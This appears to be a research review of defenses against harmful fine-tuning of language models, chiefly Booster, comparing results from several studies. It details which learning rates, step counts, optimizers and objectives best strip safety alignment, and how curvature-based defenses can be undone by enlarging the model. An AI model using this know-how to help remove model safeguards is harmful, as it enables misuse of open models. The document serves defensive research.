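The results agree with the distance argument in one respect. Each weight can move by at most 0.04 in 2,000 steps at the doubled rate, the same limit as in 4,000 steps at the standard rate. Booster's GSM8K scores for these two runs are similar, at 42.3 and 38.5, although the first run's file contained half as many harmful examples. The SFT baseline's scores differ more, at 45.8 and 58.6.

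In the published abstract of *Panacea*, Wang and colleagues write that models defended in advance can still learn harmful knowledge "with a few fine-tuning steps", but "a couple of thousand steps" would be a fairer description of their results. They tracked the SFT baseline, Vaccine and RepNoise, but not Booster, through an attack with 10% harmful data. Both defended models became harmful, but more slowly than the baseline, whose harmful score hardly rose at first and then jumped in the last few hundred of the 2,000 steps.

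At still higher learning rates, defenses of this kind can lose all their effect. In *Antidote*, Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned at a learning rate of 0.0001 on 5,000 examples, with harmful shares from 0% to 50%. The average harmful score was 73.5 for the SFT baseline, 73.7 for Vaccine and 72.3 for RepNoise. With only 100 examples, 20 of them harmful, all three models still scored between 65 and 67. The researchers did not test Booster. Weak initial alignment may account for part of these scores, since the baseline scored 52.3 even with no harmful data.

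The standard learning rate is low compared with those in other attack studies. Rosati and colleagues found, when choosing attacks to test RepNoise, that rates below 0.00003 didn't produce harmful models, while a rate of 0.0005 often produced models that no longer wrote fluently. They used three rates from 0.00003 to 0.00008. *Beyond Average Safety*, from September 2026, still tests Booster and competing defenses at 0.00001, with 1,000 examples and 20 epochs.

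### Could the provider just cap the settings?

The provider runs the training, so it can refuse aggressive settings. In *Benign Samples Matter!*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied harmless-looking examples that damage a model's safety when it trains on them. They found that harmfulness increased with the learning rate and leveled off above 0.00005, and they suggest a conservative rate as a simple and effective mitigation.

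A low learning rate is not enough if the run can be long. Booster's score of 50.9 with 2,500 examples came from a run at the low standard rate. Capping the number of epochs is not enough either, because the number of steps also depends on the size of the file and the batch. Twenty epochs on 1,000 examples take 2,000 steps with batches of ten and 20,000 steps with batches of one, and Microsoft's service lets customers choose the batch size. A useful cap would have to limit the learning rate times the total number of steps, counted across jobs if customers can fine-tune the same model again.

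Such a cap reduces accuracy much more for some customers than for others. With Booster, accuracy on SST2 was 92.7% after training on 500 examples and 94.6% after 2,500, so a customer with an easy classification task would hardly notice. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 13.7% with 500 examples to 21.3% with 2,000, so limiting that customer to the smaller run would reduce accuracy by more than a third. Accuracy might fall less if the provider capped the steps but still used all 2,000 examples, but none of these studies tried this. In *Antidote*, Huang and colleagues argue that good accuracy requires a sufficiently large learning rate, and that defenses that depend on gentle settings are therefore inadequate.

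The GSM8K results suggest that adding Lisa during fine-tuning is a better compromise than tightly capping the number of examples. If a customer submits 2,000 examples, 10% of them harmful, and a provider using Booster accepts only 500, the model has a harmful score of 3.6 and an accuracy of 13.7%. If the provider accepts all 2,000 and adds Lisa, the harmful score falls to 2.0 and accuracy rises to 16.1%, though accuracy is still about five points lower than with Booster alone on all 2,000. Huang and colleagues didn't repeat this test on SST2, where Lisa by itself weakens as the number of examples grows.

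A provider can also allow a more aggressive run and repair the model afterwards. Panacea does this by adding one final shift to the weights in the direction that raises the harmful loss fastest, opposite to Booster's simulated step. On GSM8K at the doubled learning rate, with 10% harmful data, it lowered the harmful score from 45.8 to 20.1 without reducing accuracy, and it added 15 minutes to each job. Doubling the length of the shift lowered the score to 7.2, but accuracy fell from 16.7% to 13.5%.

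## Attackers who hold the model's weights

Huang and colleagues designed Booster for a service in which the provider runs the fine-tuning, so poor results against an attacker who has downloaded the weights don't contradict their claims. Researchers still test Booster in that setting because its protection is built into the weights, so a downloaded copy includes it.

An attacker with the weights can leave out benign data. This matters for Booster in particular because benign gradients keep AdamW from enlarging small harmful gradients. Zloczower and colleagues also point out that the provider must choose a defense before release, and the attacker can then choose how long to train. They count an attack as successful only if the model becomes harmful and keeps its general ability, since a model that writes nonsense is of little use.

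### Harmful-only training for 3,375 steps

Zloczower and colleagues applied six defenses, including Booster, Vaccine and CTRAP, to each of four chat models: Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B-β. They attacked every defended model, and the four originals, by training LoRA matrices solely on 9,000 harmful BeaverTails examples. They ran each attack for three epochs (3,375 steps) at each of three peak learning rates, for a total of 72 runs on defended models, 12 of them with Booster.

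They measured harmfulness by averaging StrongREJECT scores over 1,000 unseen prompts. StrongREJECT is an automated judge that scores each answer from 0 to 1 by how useful it is for the harmful request. They measured capability by average accuracy on 600 multiple-choice questions.

The learning rate in these runs rises to a peak and then falls. Multiplying the learning rate by the number of steps gives a rough limit on how far a weight can move. This limit is about 0.017 at the lowest peak rate and 0.17 at the highest, compared with 0.02 in the standard attack on a provider's service. At the lowest peak rate, this attack therefore differs from the standard one mainly in its data.

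All 72 defended models ended more harmful than they began. Harmfulness rose by 0.372 on average, with a range of 0.022 to 0.520. Because that count includes even the smallest rise, comparing each model with an undefended one after the same attack is more informative. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model. Booster therefore lowered the final harmfulness by at most 0.013, or about 2.5%. The defended Llama-3.1 models also converged to the undefended model's level at the two lower learning rates.

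The defenses didn't delay the attack much either. In most runs, harmfulness rose within the first epoch, over about the same amount of training text as in the undefended model. Booster did make one of the models, Zephyr, less harmful than the original before the attack.

The one clear exception to the general failure is VAA (vulnerability-aware alignment) on Zephyr. VAA runs a trial attack to find which safety examples the model forgets, then gives those examples more weight in training. Harmfulness on Zephyr never exceeded 0.069 at any learning rate. But the VAA version's capability was only 0.425 at release, compared with 0.664 for the original model, and it fell to 0.378 after the attack at the highest learning rate. On Qwen3 at that rate, the VAA version's harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, while its capability fell from 0.455 to 0.255, close to the 0.25 expected from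 guessing among four options. Some of VAA's apparent resistance may therefore come from damage to the model.

CTRAP is supposed to cause such damage, but only when someone trains the model on harmful data. On Zephyr at the highest rate, the model's harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521, while its measured capability fell by only about an eighth, from 0.574 to 0.501, well short of a collapse.

Zloczower and colleagues ran each setting only once, with one attack dataset and one training objective. The three learning rates are different attacks, so they don't count as repeats. The team tuned four of the defenses on a measure combining harmfulness and capability, but for Booster and CTRAP they used the last saved checkpoint. Because Booster is so sensitive to its step size, a better-tuned version might have resisted the attack for longer. However, the attack data came from the same collection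 as the data used to build the defenses, which should have helped the defenders.

### Training every weight

Someone who has the weights can also train all of them instead of using LoRA. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks*, the paper that introduced PATCHER, compares five alignment methods under this attack. The attack trains the model for 2,000 steps on a mixture of 200 harmful examples and 800 mathematics problems from GSM8K, at the usual learning rate of 0.00001.

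The table shows attack success rates, the percentages of answers that the AI judge Qwen3-Max gives its worst grade. The first three columns show results for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on three separate sets of prompts. The other columns show averages over the three sets.

| Defense | AdvBench | BeaverTails | HEx-PHI | Qwen2.5-1.5B average | Qwen3-4B average | Llama3-8B average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
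| SFT baseline | 56.0 | 38.8 | 58.6 | 51.1 | 54.4 | 76.8 |
| Vaccine | 72.6 | 48.5 | 71.7 | 64.3 | 60.4 | 80.8 |
| Booster | 57.4 | 43.4 | 63.9 | 54.9 | 53.4 | 76.8 |
| TAR | 91.2 | 79.6 | 93.5 | 88.1 | 88.1 | 73.9 |
| PATCHER | 18.2 | 18.1 | 26.5 | 20.9 | 28.2 | 46.0 |

Booster makes no clear difference on any of the three models. On Qwen2.5-1.5B it scores slightly worse than ordinary alignment, but its results have a standard deviation of about four to seven points across five random seeds, so the gap could be due to chance. PATCHER, which trains refusals at the weights reached by a long simulated attack, has a lower average than the SFT baseline by 59% on Qwen2.5-1.5B, 48% on Qwen3-4B and 40% on Llama3-8B.

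PATCHER's lead also depends on the attacker's data. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, it is 30 points better than SFT when the harmful examples come from BeaverTails, which also supplied PATCHER's training data. The lead falls to 21 points with examples from PKU-SafeRLHF and to 9 with examples from Toxic-DPO, neither of which was used in training. Booster is within two points of SFT on both of these datasets.

The same researchers repeated the attack on Qwen2.5-1.5B with LoRA at rank 32, keeping the learning rate at 0.00001. Attack success was 0.4% for Booster and only 1.3% for SFT, the undefended model. The SFT model still solved 16.0% of the GSM8K problems, so its attack success was low because the attack was too weak, not because the model was broken. At five times the learning rate, attack success was 62.7% for Booster and 67.5% for SFT. The standard test bed for provider services also uses rank 32 and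 a learning rate of 0.00001, but these settings do more damage to Llama-2-7B there, so the strength of the attack depends on the model.

The Booster model in this comparison seems to have been impaired. After fine-tuning on a mixture of harmful examples and everyday instructions, it scored 14.6% on MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge on which guessing gives 25%. The SFT model scored 35.7%. After the rank-32 LoRA attack at the lower rate, Booster solved 8.0% of the GSM8K problems, half as many as SFT. Huang and colleagues found no such loss in their own tests, so the settings used here may have been poorly suited to Booster. The judge rarely gives incoherent answers its worst grade, so the damage probably didn't directly inflate the attack's success against Booster, but poor tuning may also have weakened the refusals Booster learned.

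### Other learning rates, optimizers and objectives

The next table shows average attack success on Qwen2.5-1.5B for different training settings when the attacker trains every weight. RMSProp and Muon are optimizers that can replace AdamW.

| Attack setting | SFT baseline | Vaccine | Booster | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, 0.00001 | 51.1 | 64.3 | 54.9 | 20.9 |
| AdamW, 0.00002 | 57.3 | 64.9 | 58.3 | 44.7 |
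| AdamW, 0.00005 | 79.9 | 68.3 | 82.4 | 64.4 |
| AdamW, 0.0001 | 70.2 | 77.3 | 69.7 | 59.1 |
| RMSProp | 55.7 | 63.5 | 55.1 | 44.9 |
| Muon | 7.1 | 27.7 | 1.9 | 4.0 |

Booster stays within a few points of SFT throughout. PATCHER remains better than SFT at every learning rate, but doubling the learning rate more than doubles the attack's success against it.

Booster has the lowest score in the bottom row, 1.9%, but this is not evidence that it resists Muon, because Muon hardly worked on the undefended model either. Muon more likely learned too slowly than broke the models. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati and colleagues retrained a Llama-3.1-8B model on knowledge that an earlier procedure had removed. At a learning rate of 0.00001, AdamW reached their target in about 26 steps, while Muon had not reached it after 765. If the PATCHER comparison kept its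 default learning rate for Muon, the Muon attack was probably far from finished.

Attack success falls for SFT, Booster and PATCHER when the learning rate rises from 0.00005 to 0.0001, possibly because the higher rate damages the model. The paper reports no accuracy figures for those runs, but in its rank-32 LoRA tests, raising the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.00005 cut GSM8K accuracy from 16.0% to 9.0% for SFT and from 8.0% to 2.4% for Booster.

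*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* also varies the benign data, the batch size, the learning-rate schedule, the training objective and the order of the data. Including the changes of learning rate and optimizer, it tests 17 variations on the full-parameter attack. In 14 of them, the attack succeeds more often against Booster than against SFT. The exceptions are the attack with the Muon optimizer and two settings in which the difference is less than one point.

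The gap is largest for attacks that begin by making the model's own refusals less likely, then continue with ordinary harmful training. In one of these, attack success was 79.6% for Booster, 28.1% for PATCHER and 21.3% for SFT. Booster's penalty prepares the model for steps that lower the harmful loss, so it predictably doesn't help against a different kind of step, but the amount of harm it does is surprising. One possible reason is that ordinary alignment raises the loss on compliant answers, while Booster leaves it close to the pretrained model's level. Once the refusals are gone, a model that still assigns fairly high probability to compliant answers has less to relearn. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the comparison seems to rest on single runs.

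### The choice of judge

How Booster compares with SFT also depends on who grades the answers. The researchers had four other AI models grade answers after the main attack on Qwen2.5-1.5B. The table shows average attack success according to each judge:

| Judge | SFT baseline | Vaccine | Booster | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 51.1 | 64.3 | 54.9 | 20.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.6 | 49.6 | 38.2 | 16.9 |
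| Kimi-K2.5 | 21.4 | 51.5 | 35.1 | 15.7 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 13.5 | 36.1 | 24.5 | 10.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 15.5 | 41.2 | 27.6 | 11.5 |

Attack success is nearly the same for Booster and SFT when Qwen3-Max is the judge, but 64% to 81% higher for Booster with any of the other four judges. PATCHER reduces attack success relative to SFT by 59% with Qwen3-Max, but by only 22% to 27% with the others.

To check the judge Qwen3-Max, a computer science student labeled 650 answers by hand. Qwen3-Max marked 139 of them as harmful and the student marked 137, with 108 marked by both. Qwen3-Max doesn't seem to overcount in total, though it is often wrong about individual answers. The paper reports no check of this kind for the other four judges, so it's unclear which set of numbers is closer to the truth. On average over the three sets of prompts, none of the five judges rates Booster as safer than ordinary alignment.

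### Attackers and defenders who tune their settings

An attack with fixed settings can make a defense look good by accident, as the Muon result shows. To avoid this, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) searched for the best settings for each attack in *TamperBench*, a public toolkit for testing open-weight models. For most pairings of a model and an attack, they ran 40 trials that varied the learning rate, the number of steps and other choices. They kept the most harmful result among the trials that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than 10%.

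Without the limit on lost capability, the search on an undefended Qwen3-8B picked a run that cut the model's MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%. Such a model agrees to harmful requests but may not be able to help much with them.

Hossain and colleagues reimplemented Booster and tested it on Llama-2-7B. After a LoRA attack, the StrongREJECT score was 0.18 without Booster and 0.03 with it, so their version does protect against a mild attack. They then applied Booster, with its published default settings, to three 8B models and ran the full set of tuned attacks. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the undefended model averaged 0.85 over the malicious attacks, and the model with Booster averaged within 0.04 of that. The two averages were equally close on Qwen3-8B.

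Because Booster was designed for a weaker attacker, they also tested it against a weaker attack. This attack takes at most 64 steps, and only 2% of its data is harmful. With their batch size of 16, the model sees at most about 20 harmful examples. They ran 30 trials of different Booster settings against this attack, including values of λ from 1 to 20 and of α from 0.01 to 0.5, and kept the safest model.

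Tuning Booster lowered the score after the weakened attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. Against the full-strength LoRA attack, every tested version of Booster, tuned or not, scored at least 0.82.

This doesn't rule out that some settings would work, because the search selected only for resistance to the weakened attack. It also trained each candidate for only one or two epochs. With Booster's usual 5,000 examples and batches of ten, that is 500 to 1,000 updates, compared with 10,000 in the original paper, and even the longest run in the search had only 5,000 updates. A longer alignment stage tuned against the strong attack might do better, but the default settings also failed, and there is no evidence that it would.

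TamperBench also measured how much Booster degrades the model for honest users, which earlier tests had barely done. With default settings, Booster lowered the MMLU-Pro accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.14, from about 0.45. Tuning the settings reduced the drop to 0.08. Huang and colleagues' conclusion that Booster doesn't significantly hurt general reasoning therefore doesn't seem to hold for every model.

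### What theory says about slowing an attacker

A provider would like a guarantee that harmful training will be slow whatever settings the attacker picks. Most attempts at one start from the curvature of the harmful loss. Training becomes unstable if its steps are too long for the steepest curve in the loss, and short steps make slow progress along the flatter directions. The ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest is the condition number, κ. For a bowl-shaped loss and plain gradient descent with a suitable fixed step size, a classical result says that

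(distance to the minimum after t steps)² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ · (starting distance)²

After 2,000 steps, the right-hand side falls to about 14% of its starting value if κ is 1,000, and only to 99.8% if κ is a million. But this is an upper bound on the remaining distance, so an attacker may cover that distance much sooner.

In their paper on model immunization, Nguyen and colleagues instead look for a lower limit, and prove that the harmful loss must stay high if the condition number κ is large and the harmful gradients are small at every step of the attack. Their method, BECON, therefore combines a penalty much like Booster's with terms that raise κ. The theorem supports the idea behind Booster, but Booster's penalty directly controls the gradients only near the released weights. The theorem also assumes a bowl-shaped loss and plain gradient descent, while a real attacker can use AdamW.

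Rosati and colleagues prove a more discouraging result. They start by building a defense, SpecDef, that makes the curvature extreme. It enlarges the numbers in some of the model's weight matrices and adds layers that cancel the effect, so the model's answers hardly change but training on them tends to diverge. At high enough settings, it stopped ordinary training at every learning rate they tried, on models with up to 20 billion weights. (It also stops harmless fine-tuning, which would make it awkward for most open releases.)

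They then show that an attacker who understands the defense can undo it by making the model larger. If the defense has raised the largest stretching factor of any weight matrix to M, the attacker can reduce it to the k-th root of M by making the model about k times as large. When M is one million, doubling the model's size reduces the factor to 1,000, and tripling the size reduces it to 100. Even an enormous increase in M therefore forces the attacker to enlarge the model only modestly. On a small model with 360 million weights, undoing the strongest version they tested raised memory use from 1.6 to 9.3 GB and the time per training step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds.

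The proof covers defenses that slow training by inflating curvature, under some technical assumptions about the network. Booster instead tries to make the harmful loss flat near the released weights, so the proof doesn't apply to it directly, though it does rule out the most obvious way to strengthen it. Rosati and colleagues argue that flattening the loss alone is still unlikely to work, because an attacker can take larger training steps where the loss is flat without making training unstable.

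### How much does the defense cost an attacker?

A defense can be useful even if it can be broken. Most people who fine-tune open models aren't attackers, and some attackers have little skill, money or patience. Rosati and colleagues accept that slowing harmful training helps prevent accidents and can deter attackers with few resources, though they don't expect it to stop a state. This argument is reasonable, but its strength depends on how much harder a defense makes harmful training.

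The older defenses usually don't slow these attackers much. Rosati and colleagues counted the training steps that different versions of Llama-3.1-8B needed to score above 60% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge. At the lowest of five learning rates, neither the RepNoise version nor the TAR version reached that score within 510 steps. But an attacker can choose the rate, so the fastest run matters most. In their fastest runs, the original model needed about 10 steps, the RepNoise version 30 and the TAR version 66. TAR increased the number of steps more than sixfold, partly by starting from a lower score, but 66 steps is still few. They didn't test Booster.

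Booster's longest measured delay was about 2,000 extra attack steps on SST2, in the provider's setting it was designed for. On Huang and colleagues' hardware, those steps take about six minutes, while the provider spends an extra 79 minutes on alignment. The provider spends that time only once, whereas each attacker who retrains the model must run the extra steps, which helps the defense. But in an open release only one attacker has to retrain the model, because anyone can then download the retrained copy. Attackers may not need even that copy if a comparable model without the defense is available.

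When the attacker trains every weight, there may be no delay. In the PATCHER comparison, Booster's attack success after 2,000 steps was about the same as the SFT baseline's on all three models. To measure the delay more directly, researchers would find the attacker's best settings for the defended and undefended models, then compare the computing time, including failed trials, needed to make each model equally harmful with its capability intact. Neither the PATCHER comparison nor TamperBench reports this measurement for Booster.

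In open models, Booster is easier to justify as protection against accidents than against deliberate attacks. Someone who briefly fine-tunes a downloaded model on mostly harmless data resembles TamperBench's weakened attacker more than its strong one. Against the weakened attacker, a tuned Booster reduced harm greatly on one model and modestly on another. The provider would have to weigh this benefit against the loss of general ability, which affects everyone who downloads the model, including people who never fine-tune it.
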